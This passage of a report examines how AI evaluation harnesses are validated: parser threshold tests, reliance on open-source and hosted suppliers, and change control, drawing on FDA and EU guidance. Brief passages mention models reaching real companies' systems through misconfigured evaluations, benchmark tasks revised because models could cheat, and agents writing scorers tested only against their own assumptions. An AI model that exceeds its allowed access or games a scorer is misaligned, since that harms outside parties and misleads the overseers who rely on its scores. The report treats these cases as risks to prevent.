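*Scenario testing* checks how the software interacts with its users or other systems. A tester could cut the connection to the model halfway through a run, restart the harness, and check whether it counts the interrupted tasks twice. *Error guessing* relies on the tester's knowledge of past failures. Someone who has read about the GSM8K parsers would try answers with a dollar sign, a comma in a large number, or a full stop at the end. In *exploratory testing*, the tester sets general goals with criteria for passing, then uses what each test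 shows to design the next.

FDA suggests scripted testing, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing, for high-risk functions and unscripted testing for the rest, but it does not require this. Unscripted testing may be better at finding problems in a high-risk function, and an automated script may be the easiest way to test a low-risk one. The second point applies well to harnesses, because once the safety team has a file of answers with agreed marks, the dashboard team can run the parser on it in seconds. Most of the effort is in getting experts to agree on the marks, and the threshold test justifies that effort.

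Other controls can reduce the testing a manufacturer needs to do. FDA mentions later inspection of the product, continuous monitoring and, for purchased software, the supplier's own validation work. In the example, the harness could send a person every answer the parser can't read, instead of marking it wrong. That would reveal failures to parse, but not cases where the parser extracted the wrong number.

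### Designing the tests for the threshold

The most direct check is a known-answer test of the parser, using correct answers in many formats, wrong answers, and replies with no usable answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) shows an easy way to make the correct ones, which is to take answers from mathematics benchmarks, plus some synthetic ones, and rewrite them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as by adding a space or a final full stop. Nobody needs to judge whether a scorer was right to reject such a rewrite, because any rejection is an error.

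Four scorer configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. With the library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so many of the necessary test cases are easy to think of. But Xin does not claim that a real score would fall by these amounts, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Rewrites help find faults, but estimating how often those faults occur requires a sample of realistic replies.

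Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. One scorer returned no verdict on 12.7% of the valid rewrites but was right about all the rest, so it would have looked perfect to a tester who checked only its verdicts. It also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, but not when it was smaller, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. A test set therefore needs near misses for correct answers of different sizes.

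Running only the reference answers through the scorer is not enough, because a scorer that rejects every other valid answer would still pass. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) avoids this problem by including valid alternatives to the reference answers. It tests scorers that AI agents wrote, which developers may be tempted to use for new tasks. All 19 models tested wrote scorers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's scorers rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of the valid ones. In several cases, the agent had tested its scorer on solutions that shared its mistaken assumptions. A human programmer could easily do the same, so some of the test answers should come from someone who has not seen the parser.

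A tester can also plant a defect in an answer, such as a wrong sign or unit, and check that the scorer now rejects it. It helps to pair each defect with a harmless edit, because if the mark changes after both, the scorer may be reacting to the change itself and not to the defect. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) did this with computer programs, breaking some and making edits to others that had no effect, such as adding a comment.

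A tester can also check the tests themselves by putting a defect in the scorer and seeing whether they catch it, which programmers call *mutation testing*. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) describes test harnesses whose developers planted one bug at a time in translated programs, for example by replacing an operator or shifting a constant by one, and counted how many the harnesses caught. For the threshold test, the tester could make the parser ignore minus signs. If all the known answers still get the expected marks, the set needs an answer with a minus sign.

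*Baselines* are deliberately useless models. One that refuses every task should score zero. Another could answer each task with a random answer from a different task, and should score close to zero here, though it would score at chance on a multiple-choice test. A higher score may mean that the harness is counting failures as successes. Yin and colleagues found such a fault while auditing existing benchmarks, and removed 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the parser counted skipped tests as passes. A baseline would reveal that fault only if its runs caused tests to be skipped, so the tester should also force a skip. The parser in the example rejects correct answers, and neither baseline would reveal this because neither gives correct answers.

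Comparing the results with published scores is useful if those scores come from different software, but rerunning the same harness is much weaker evidence. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a harness that mistakenly sent the model the reference answers as part of the conversation. A new configuration improved the score by producing readable answers where the original had produced none. The improvement held up on a second set of questions, but this repeat could not reveal the leak because the harness sent the reference answers there too. Simple baselines, token counts and an inspection of the inputs exposed the fault.

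Xu and Chen then planted six defects in an evaluation pipeline, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the same distortion reappeared with new questions. The design of the experiment largely determined the size of the distortion in seven of those nine, so the count does not give a general rate. Their checks also raised false alarms, and one check fired on all seven pipelines without planted defects. A team should try its checks on a sound pipeline before relying on their warnings.

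A private test of dangerous capabilities usually has no published scores to compare with. The team can still run an open model on a public benchmark, using the parts of the harness that both tests share. This would check the model call and the aggregation, but not the private test's answer key or any parsing rules written for that test.

That makes reading transcripts especially valuable. In the example, the parser rejects 152 replies, eight of which are correct. A reader who picks 47 of the 152 at random has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the eight, but must still recognize it as correct. Finding one would be a good reason to read the rest. With only 152 short answers, it may be simpler to read them all from the start.

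### Why 59 correct answers

Transcript reading comes after the run. Before it, the team would like some assurance that the parser does not reject many correct answers. Suppose it tests the parser on $n$ correct answers and requires the parser to accept every one. If the true false-rejection rate is $p$, the chance that the parser passes is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of exposing a rate of 5%, the chance of passing has to be no more than 5%:

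$$0.95^n\leq0.05,\qquad n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx58.4.$$

The team therefore needs 59 answers. A parser with a 5% false-rejection rate would still pass 4.8% of the time, while a parser that wrongly rejects one in seven would pass about once in 9,000 attempts. To have the same chance of detecting a 1% rate, the team would need 299 answers.

The 5% limit is reasonable for the model in the example. The parser has to reject at least seven of the 56 correct answers to bring the score below 25%. If it rejects answers independently, this happens about 71% of the time at a rejection rate of one in seven and about 2% of the time at a rate of 5%. For a model that solved exactly 50 tasks, a single wrong rejection would bring the score below 25%, so testing the parser on any realistic number of known answers would not remove the need to read transcripts when a score is near the threshold.

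The calculation assumes that the 59 answers are independent. Replies to the same question often share a format, so the parser may reject all of them for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rejections among eight replies to one prompt had an *intraclass correlation* of 0.53, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(8-1)\times0.53=4.71$, so 64 replies to eight questions would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones. They would have roughly a 50% chance of exposing a 5% rate, instead of 96%. The correction is approximate, and some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompts.

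*VeRA* (2026), which describes a method for generating new mathematics problems, reports two bounds to handle the same difficulty. An expert audit found no errors in 209 generated problems, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate if the problems are independent. Many were variants of the same originals, however, and counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%. The safety team could likewise use one answer from each of 59 different tasks.

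The answers also have to resemble the correct answers that the tested model will give. These are hard to collect, because the model in the example gives only 56 correct answers, and someone has to mark its answers to find them. Answers from an older model may be formatted differently. One solution is to show the tested model the correct answer to a task and ask it to write the reply it would normally give. The reply would then have the model's own formatting, though the model might write differently when it has to work out the answer itself.

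The calculation also assumes that all 59 answers are correct. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit in which two people marked 200 cases without seeing the expected marks. They agreed on 96% before discussing their differences. Judged against their final marks, the scorer wrongly rejected two of 100 valid cases and wrongly accepted two of 100 invalid ones. With only 100 valid cases, this result is still compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 6%.

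Finally, the team has to choose the answers before it sees how the parser handles them. If the parser fails and a programmer fixes it, the team needs new answers for the second test, because the programmer may have fixed only the cases in the original 59.

### Writing the record

For scripted testing of a high-risk function, FDA recommends adding the result of every test case to the usual validation record. It prefers logs and other digital records to screenshots and paper copies. A harness already produces most of these logs, so the team mainly has to keep them and write a summary. Following the pattern of FDA's spreadsheet example, the record for the invented threshold test might read:

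- *Intended use:* The parser marks final answers to 200 free-text tasks. The safety team uses the total to decide whether a model has reached the 25% threshold for stronger safeguards.
- *Risk-based analysis:* If the parser rejects correct answers, the developer may release a model without safeguards that it needs. The release committee sees only the percentage and would not notice. The parser poses a high process risk.
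- *Tested:* Parser versions 1.3 and 1.4. The attached log lists the versions of the harness, task files and inference server, with their settings.
- *Test type:* Scripted testing, followed by one hour of error guessing.
- *Goal:* Have a 95% chance of exposing a false-rejection rate of 5%, and look for wrong answers that the parser accepts.
- *Known-correct answers:* Version 1.3 failed, rejecting 9 of 59. Version 1.4 accepted all 59 answers in a new set from different tasks.
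- *Known-wrong answers:* Both versions rejected all 59, including 20 near misses.
- *Planted defects:* The tests caught 18 of 20 changes to the parser. One of the other two had no effect on its behavior. The tester added a case that catches the last one.
- *Baselines:* The always-refuse model scored 0 of 200. The random-answer model scored 1 of 200, because two tasks have the same answer.
- *Transcript reading:* Two experts read all 152 answers that version 1.3 had rejected in the release test and found eight correct ones.
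- *Deviation:* Version 1.3 rejected correct answers that ended with a unit or a full stop.
- *Conclusion:* Version 1.3 is not acceptable for this use. Version 1.4 is acceptable. Re-scoring the stored answers with version 1.4 raised the result from 48 to 56 of 200, so the model has reached the threshold.
- *When/Who:* 14 October 2026, by Ana Ruiz. Approval: signature and date.

The dashboard's record can be much shorter. It could state that researchers use the scores only to follow training, that a wrong score would not affect a safety decision, and that version 1.4 passed the automated known-answer tests on a given date. The statement about safety decisions needs rechecking later, because it would become false as soon as someone used the dashboard to decide whether to run the threshold test.

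## Relying on open-source frameworks and outside evaluation suppliers

The sample record for the 25% threshold lists the versions of a harness and an inference server that the safety team may not have written. The team could test its parser on 59 known answers, but it can't test every line of the software it downloads. Drug and device makers have the same problem when they buy software. Regulators let them start from the supplier's testing, but the makers remain responsible for showing that the software is fit for their own use.

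Under FDA's guidance, a device maker can review a supplier's development practices and validation work, then decide what further validation is needed. Some low-risk functions may need none. In the data-analysis example, the supplier had already validated the program's queries, statistics and graphs, so the manufacturer tested only the high-risk database connections itself. A good supplier therefore saves the most work on low-risk functions. A safety team could likewise trust a harness's developers to have tested the log viewer, but would still need to test the scorer that determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

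### What regulators expect a company to check

FDA suggests several ways for a manufacturer to learn about a software vendor. The manufacturer can audit the vendor on site, or ask for ISO certificates and reports on the vendor's internal controls. It can read the vendor's documents on development, quality assurance and security, including the *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components. It can examine the *data integrity* controls, which keep records complete and secure and show who changed them and when. FDA acknowledges that vendors may share little and that an audit may not be feasible or appropriate. In those cases, the manufacturer can use whatever combination of other information suits the risk.

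The second edition of ISPE's *GAMP 5* advises involving suppliers as much as possible and using their knowledge and documents. According to Wyn and Clark, it also covers service agreements, how to assess cloud providers and how to leave a contract. They point out that a company using cloud services moves some of its risk management outside the company.

The European Commission's Annex 11 is firmer about contracts. Most of its provisions use "should", but formal agreements with third parties "must exist". These agreements should clearly define the third party's responsibilities. This applies to anyone who provides, installs, configures, validates or maintains a system, and a company should treat its own IT department the same way. Whether the supplier needs an audit depends on the risk.

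Under the European Commission's 2025 draft revision, a company that relies on a supplier's testing "remains fully responsible" for it. Depending on the risk, the company should carry out an audit or a thorough assessment. It should also have the supplier's documents available on site and be able to explain them there, with the supplier's help if necessary. An AI developer that applied this rule to its harness would need someone on staff who could explain what the scorer does and why the team trusts it.

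### When the supplier is a volunteer project

People can download LM Eval without signing a contract. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has an MIT license, according to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect*. Under that license, people can use the code freely, but it comes "as is", without a warranty. A company that wanted the formal agreement in Annex 11 would therefore have no other party to sign it.

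Drug companies have already had to manage the risks of relying on open-source software. *GAMP® Considerations When Relying on Open-Source Software* (Canterbury and Druar, 2022) describes two options. A company can have its own staff join the project, report bugs and follow the updates in detail, or it can pay a third party to do this. Hiring a third party does not remove the risk, and the company remains responsible for keeping its systems in a validated state either way.

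Canterbury and Druar also recommend an inventory of open-source components, including those inside commercial products. They cite a 2020 report in which 99% of 1,253 audited applications contained open-source code. These components often depend on others, several layers deep. In 2016 an angry developer deleted left-pad, a tiny package that aligned text, and hundreds of projects stopped working until the community replaced it about two hours later. A similar failure in an evaluation harness would be disruptive but easy to notice.

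Their list also includes whether the project has enough people to survive, whether its documentation is good, who decides on changes, and whether the downloaded copy matches the intended version. They put most open-source software in category 1, where the inherent risk is low. That is reasonable for an operating system or a text-alignment package but a poor fit for a scorer, where a fault changes the result directly.

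An open project also gives its users things that a commercial vendor usually keeps private, such as the code and the discussion behind each change. A team can use these to replace much of a supplier audit:

| Usual evidence about a supplier | Possible substitute for an open-source harness |
|---|---|
| On-site audit | Read the scorer's code and the discussion of recent changes to it |
| Quality certificates | Run the project's tests, then plant a fault and see whether they catch it |
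| Development procedures | Find out who can approve a change and what checks it has to pass |
| Complaint records | Search the public issues for wrong scores and see how long each took to fix |
| Security documents | Read past security fixes and find out how to report a new problem |
| Service contract | Give a named employee the job of following the project, and keep a copy of the code |

All of this takes time from someone who can read the code. A developer without such a person benefits little from the code being public.

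### Evidence from LM Eval, HELM and Inspect

The most useful evidence about LM Eval is its public history of faults. The corrections to its MMLU code and its call to Math-Verify show that the project responds to reports of wrong scores, but also that such faults can get through its review and stay in released versions. A harness with no recorded scoring bugs would not necessarily be better, because its users might not be checking.

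The best evidence for trusting HELM is that its MMLU scores came close to those from Berkeley's separately written code. This is good evidence for HELM's MMLU task as it was in 2023, but very little evidence for its other tasks. HELM's Stanford team also publishes the prompts and replies behind its leaderboards, so outsiders can rescore the replies with a different scorer.

Inspect has detailed release notes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, and many entries link to the change. One entry describes a change to the order of text and images in some prompts and includes a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun". A team with an earlier score needs this kind of warning. But the whole entry for version 0.3.279 is "Internal improvements." A team would have to read the code to find out whether that release affected its scores.

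Two of the October fixes to Inspect concern scoring. The `exact()` and `f1()` scorers gave a perfect mark when normalization, which tidies up text before a comparison, left the reference answer empty. This could happen, for example, if a scorer strips punctuation and the answer is only a symbol. The other fault affected multiple-choice questions with a blank option, which could shift the answer letters. If the blank were option B and the harness skipped it, the text meant for C would become B, and the answer key would point to the wrong option. Inspect now rejects such questions.

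Outsiders can also run Inspect's tests, using a command in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai* package. A passed test is only useful if the test is able to fail, and in October the developers repaired one that could not. Before counting passed tests as evidence, it is therefore a good idea to plant a few faults in the software and check that the tests catch them.

It can be hard to tell who the supplier is. Inspect is the framework, but many people run it with a separate library of ready-made benchmarks. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) describes how that library is organized as of version 0.30.0, released on 23 November. The package details list AISI as the author, but Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the library. There is also a register of evaluations that other people have written and host elsewhere. A developer that reports having "used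 Inspect" could therefore be relying on AISI for the harness, Generality Labs for the task, or a third party for the scorer.

Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that show it. The maintainers use these logs to judge the fault's cause and severity. This resembles a commercial supplier's complaint procedure. The approval rule should keep careless changes out, and logs are better evidence than a vague description. But an outside user who already has a correction can't submit it directly and may have to change a private copy while waiting.

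The library is still in beta and accepts Inspect 0.3.285 or any later version. Two teams using the same version of the benchmarks can therefore have different harness code, unless they pin the versions of both the library and Inspect.

AISI's release notes also show that the developers actively respond to security problems. Several October changes limit what an AI agent can do from inside its *sandbox*, the isolated environment where it works. In version 0.3.286, the developers tightened the rules for reading files even though this would break some existing setups. A team that stays on an older version to preserve its validation evidence also keeps the weaknesses that later versions fix. Canterbury and Druar recommend using the latest stable release for this reason, but they admit that code may then stop working as it used to.

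### Does wide use find the bugs?

People often trust open-source software because so many others use it. Regulators accept a version of this argument for purchased software. The glossary of Annex 11 defines commercial off-the-shelf software as software "whose fitness for use is demonstrated by a broad spectrum of users". For evaluation harnesses, the argument depends on four assumptions:

1. Many people use the function in question, with similar inputs.
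2. A fault in it produces something that they can see.
3. The people who see it have a reason to report it.
4. The version that they used is close enough to the one now in use.

The first is often doubtful. In late August 2025, the code repository for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* had 1,281 stars and 286 forks (copies made by other developers). These numbers measure interest in the project as a whole, not how many people have run a particular benchmark or checked its scores.

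Wrong results are also harder to notice than crashes or missing features, which users report quickly because they can't finish their work. In the issues that Zhao and colleagues sorted, missing features and poor documentation were far more common than code that silently returned a wrong result. Some of that difference may be real, but part of it probably reflects what users notice. Suppose that 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference answers become empty during normalization. Inspect's old scorers would have raised a model's score by at most half a percentage point, and few people would investigate such a small increase.

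A company will probably complain if a harness scores its model too low on a public benchmark, but it has less reason to complain if the harness scores every model too high, because its ranking doesn't suffer. If the error helped only one model, rivals would have a reason to complain, but they would first have to discover it. Users do sometimes report scores that are too high, as with LM Eval's summarization bug, but a nearly perfect score from a small model is much easier to notice than an extra half point.

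In a private test of dangerous capabilities, the shared parts of the harness may benefit from wide use, but the private answer key and scorer do not because few people use them.

Inspect, for example, had 11 releases in October, and each was the newest for two and a half days on average. Much of the code stays the same from one release to the next, so experience with an old version is still useful, but nobody has broad experience with a function that changed a few days ago.

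Wide use is therefore decent evidence that the commonly used parts of a harness work, especially where failures are obvious. For a scorer, a team should look for evidence that someone has checked its scores. If the issue tracker contains no complaints about a benchmark, the scorer may be correct, or perhaps nobody has checked it.

### The hosted model is a supplier too

A developer that tests its own model usually controls the servers that run it. Outside evaluators often have to send their questions to a company that hosts the model, and that company can affect the score even if it uses the same weights as the developer.

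Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested several open models through different hosts, keeping everything else the same. It used GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, and averaged four runs. Every model's scores differed between hosts, by varying amounts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut replies off below the length they advertised.

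When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who tested only high effort would have received a normal-looking score with the wrong label.

Part of the variation arose because Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores. More careful error handling would not catch every problem, because a host that cuts a reply short or ignores a setting may not return an error. Small gaps could also be due to chance. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and temperatures, and those differences were not statistically significant.

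The interface can also affect a model's score. Many hosts accept requests in a format that OpenAI made popular, which lets evaluators use one program for many models. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between that format and its own on tau-bench, a test in which models deal with simulated users. MiniMax has an interest in people using its interface, but an evaluator can check the claim by running the test with both formats.

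In FDA's example of managing a hosted product, the manufacturer signs a service agreement that covers matters such as security, data integrity, availability and changes. The vendor then documents each automatic update to the functions the manufacturer has named, including the test results. The manufacturer considers how the update affects its own use and runs tests suited to the risk. The European draft would go further by having the contract cover the release of new versions and the customer's chance to test them beforehand.

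A large AI company might be able to negotiate such terms with a model host, but a university group that pays by the token probably can't. The group can still run some cheap checks before each evaluation. It can ask a question that needs a very long answer to see whether the host respects the advertised limit. If replies at low and high reasoning effort have the same average length, the setting may not be reaching the model. The group can also run a few dozen questions on a model whose score through another host is already known, and compare the results.

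The model developer's own service is often the best reference for these comparisons because it is the host most likely to run the model correctly. But Epoch AI warns that it often has weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, so evaluators may not want to send it private questions. As a compromise, evaluators can compare the developer's service with a more secure host on public questions, then run the private test only on the more secure host.

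Epoch AI also found that hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix such problems over time, but people want independent scores most urgently in the first days after a release, when hosts are least reliable.

### Misconfigured evaluations and outside partners

A supplier's mistake can give a model access to other companies' systems, as well as produce a wrong score. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach the systems of real companies. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, and Google in September. An outside partner had run some of these evaluations.

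The comparison with drug testing is weaker here. A badly configured laboratory instrument can lead a manufacturer to release a bad batch, but an AI agent can harm uninvolved people and companies during the test itself. A developer and its partner therefore have to agree on the safety of the test as well as the accuracy of the result.

The European rules still provide a useful model. Configuration is among the tasks for which Annex 11 requires a formal agreement. Under the draft revision, the company should verify that a system is correctly installed and configured before any testing starts. Its contract should also cover incident reports, audits and the resolution of problems. For an evaluation of an AI agent, the agreement could settle these points:

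- which systems, accounts and networks the model may reach, in a written configuration that both parties approve
- who sets up the test environment, and who else checks it before the first run
- who watches the run and has the authority to stop it
- who can change the configuration once testing has begun, and whether the other party has to approve
- how soon the partner must report an incident to the developer, and which of them contacts any outside company affected

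Naming a second person to check the environment may be the most valuable of these. If the agreement requires only that the environment be secure, the developer can reasonably assume that the partner has checked it, and the partner can reasonably assume that the developer has approved it, so nobody checks it.

The check also has to cover the running environment, because a harness may not apply every setting in the configuration file. In October 2026, AISI added a warning to Inspect that appears when the harness does not use a sandbox configuration the user supplied. If a partner sends only the configuration file, the developer can see what the partner intended to run but not what is running. Before giving the model access, the two parties should test the live environment with a harmless program and confirm that the program can reach only the systems on the approved list.

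## Changing the harness without losing comparability

The evidence a team collects about its harness and suppliers applies only to the versions it examined. Harnesses such as Inspect change every few days, and the team will also be fixing its own parser. After any such change, the old evidence may no longer hold, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones even if the change was a clear improvement.

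Drug and device makers handle updates to validated software with *change control*. Someone describes the proposed change and identifies which functions it could affect. The firm retests those functions as thoroughly as the risk requires, an authorized person approves the change, and the firm keeps a record. The firm therefore doesn't have to revalidate the whole system after every update.

When an AI evaluation team records a change to its harness, it should also record how the change affects scores it has already reported. Readers mostly use AI scores to compare models, which may have been released a year apart, whereas a batch of drug tablets passes or fails against a fixed limit.

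### FDA's two routes for reporting a change

Makers of the highest-risk devices need FDA's approval before selling them, and must then report changes to their manufacturing, including changes to production and quality software. FDA says the manufacturer should submit a *30-day notice* if a change may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The notice gives the agency time to object before the manufacturer distributes devices made in the new way. Other changes may be suitable for the next annual report.

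FDA's example is a *manufacturing execution system*, the software that runs a production line. If the system only manages workflow, tracks progress and raises alerts, a failure would disrupt the work without altering the settings that make the device safe, so changes generally go in the annual report. If it also adjusts critical settings such as temperature or pressure, changes to that function may need a 30-day notice.

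An AI developer could sort harness changes with the same test. In the earlier example, a score of 25% triggers stronger safeguards. A change to the parser, the time limit or the treatment of missing replies could hide the fact that a model has reached that threshold. Before using the new version, the team would notify the people who rely on the score and give them results from both versions. It could wait to report a new log viewer until its next periodic safety report. No regulator receives such notices at present, so the team would send them to the release committee and, for published scores, to the public.

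Some changes that seem to belong in the periodic list need advance notice instead. Suppose a programmer speeds up the harness by running 50 tasks at once instead of 10. If each task gets less processing power, more tasks will reach the time limit and count as failures. Under FDA's test, a possible effect is enough, so this change needs advance notice unless the team has shown that the marks stay the same.

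### What a team can reuse after a change

A harness runs its stages in a fixed order, ending with the statistical model that turns marks into a result. A change to one stage affects only that stage and the ones after it, so the team can reuse any output it stored from earlier stages.

| What changed | What the team can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | All marks | Recalculate every model's result |
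| Scorer | All outputs, if it kept them whole | Re-score every model and read the outputs whose marks changed |
| Prompt | The tasks only | Run several models with both versions |
| Scaffold | The tasks only | Run several models with both versions, and check time and memory limits |
| Task set | Outputs for the unchanged tasks | Run the new and corrected tasks, and report the unchanged ones separately |
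| Dependencies | Depends on what the component does | Test the stage that uses it, then follow that stage's row |

*Re-scoring* means applying a new scorer to stored outputs without running the model again. Suppose a model got 300 of 500 questions right under the old scorer. The new one turns 30 marks from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so the total is now 325. The score has risen from 60% to 65%, or by

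$$\frac{30-5}{500}=0.05,$$

although the model is the same and so is every word it wrote. If the team had run the model again, random variation in the replies would have blurred the effect of the scorer.

Somebody should read all 35 outputs whose marks changed. The 30 now marked correct may be correct answers that the old parser failed to extract, or they may include wrong answers that a looser parser now accepts. Somebody should also read the changed outputs when the total score stays the same, because 20 changes in each direction would change 40 marks and still leave the score at 60%.

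The team can't just add five points to older models' scores, because a model that never used the format the old parser mishandled would gain nothing from the new one. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded stored outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the rules for scoring and reporting could reverse a ranking. On tau-bench, the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended on the grader. The largest shift was on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, where the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass. Redefining a pass changes what the score means as much as it changes the software, and a team should describe it that way.

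A better scorer may also require a new threshold. If experts chose 25% because they believed that a model able to solve a quarter of the tasks would be dangerous, the threshold should stay the same and the re-scored result should count. If they chose it by adding a margin to an older model's score, they need to re-score the older model and recalculate the threshold. The team should write down which case applies before it sees any new scores, because a developer whose model has just crossed the threshold will be tempted to raise it.

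Re-scoring has limits. It could not fully repair DROP, for example, because the harness had never stored the missing digits. It is also less exact if the scorer is a language model, which may score the same output differently on another run.

### Prompts and scaffolds need an overlap period

After a change to the prompt or scaffold, the team has to run the model again, because the stored outputs came from a different input and nobody can calculate what the model would have written. The team also needs an overlap period, in which it runs the same models on the same tasks with both versions. Otherwise, a new model's higher score could come from the model or from the new prompt or scaffold.

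METR (2026) did this when it moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It ran five models on its existing tasks with both and estimated each model's 50% time horizon:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR also compared each model's results task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria than with Inspect by a statistically significant margin. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was a third longer with Inspect. A large gap between two estimated horizons can therefore be noise, and comparing results on individual tasks is more informative.

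Each Inspect horizon also fell within the confidence interval of the corresponding Vivaria horizon, but this is weak evidence that the harnesses are equivalent. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both harnesses ran the same tasks. METR acknowledges that the intervals overstate how much two runs should differ.

Both affected models are from OpenAI, and the other three are from Anthropic. Five models are too few to tell whether this is a coincidence, but an overlap with only Claude models would have shown no significant difference. A team should therefore include models from several developers in the overlap.

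Evaluators also have to run the overlap before companies withdraw the old models. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on its new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but only with the old harness.

### Three public revisions

METR changed both its harness and its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first version. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

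METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weaker check than it seems because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

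METR published both sets of results and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Readers can compare those 14 across versions and with one another. The other 19 have results only from the first version, so comparing them with newer models would mix two task sets. METR considers the new suite an improvement but says it measures a slightly different quantity. METR had run three models on the new tasks with both harnesses and found very similar horizons (116 and 119 minutes for o3), so it could attribute most of the revision to the tasks and random noise. Without this overlap, no one could have separated the effects of the new harness from those of the new tasks.

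The second METR revision changed only the statistical model. METR predicts a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ with the curve

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) found that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the available tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the end of the suite, where there are few data, and a flatter curve gets there later. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

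This revision is the easiest to judge because the correction needed only stored scores. METR could therefore recalculate every model's result, and all the figures now on its tracker are comparable in this respect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes the correction in a dated list of updates. Figures copied before the correction can still mislead. Someone who noted 14.5 hours in February and compared it with the result for GPT-5.4, which METR added in April, would be comparing results from two different formulas. The January figures for GPT-5 and the other models also predate the correction.

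METR's follow-up work shows why a statistical model needs testing like any other code. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. So a scorer fix that credits an AI model with more short tasks could make it look less capable, and a team that checked only the scorer would not expect this.

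Outside work suggests that METR's trend is more stable than its individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. These variations changed the estimated human times but kept the same tasks, whereas changing the choice of tasks had shifted the doubling time by a fifth. The suite has since changed again, with METR's November update adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone extending the earlier trend line will therefore have to check which models have results on both suites.

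FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed in June 2026, leaving 338 of the original 350. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow after human review. Such a warning is good practice because people keep quoting a benchmark's scores while its owner repairs it.

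backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch calculated v2 scores for a selection of notable older models, and those are comparable with new results. For other models, a v1 score is comparable only with other v1 scores. If one model got 40% on v1 and its successor got 55% on v2, some of the 15 points would come from the corrections, and the similar rankings wouldn't reveal how many.

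Old models that nobody can run any more can still be partly compared with new ones. Epoch's counts imply that 203 problems stayed the same, so anyone with an old model's results for each problem could calculate its score on those 203 and compare it with a new model's score on them. The comparison would cover only the problems that were sound from the start, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

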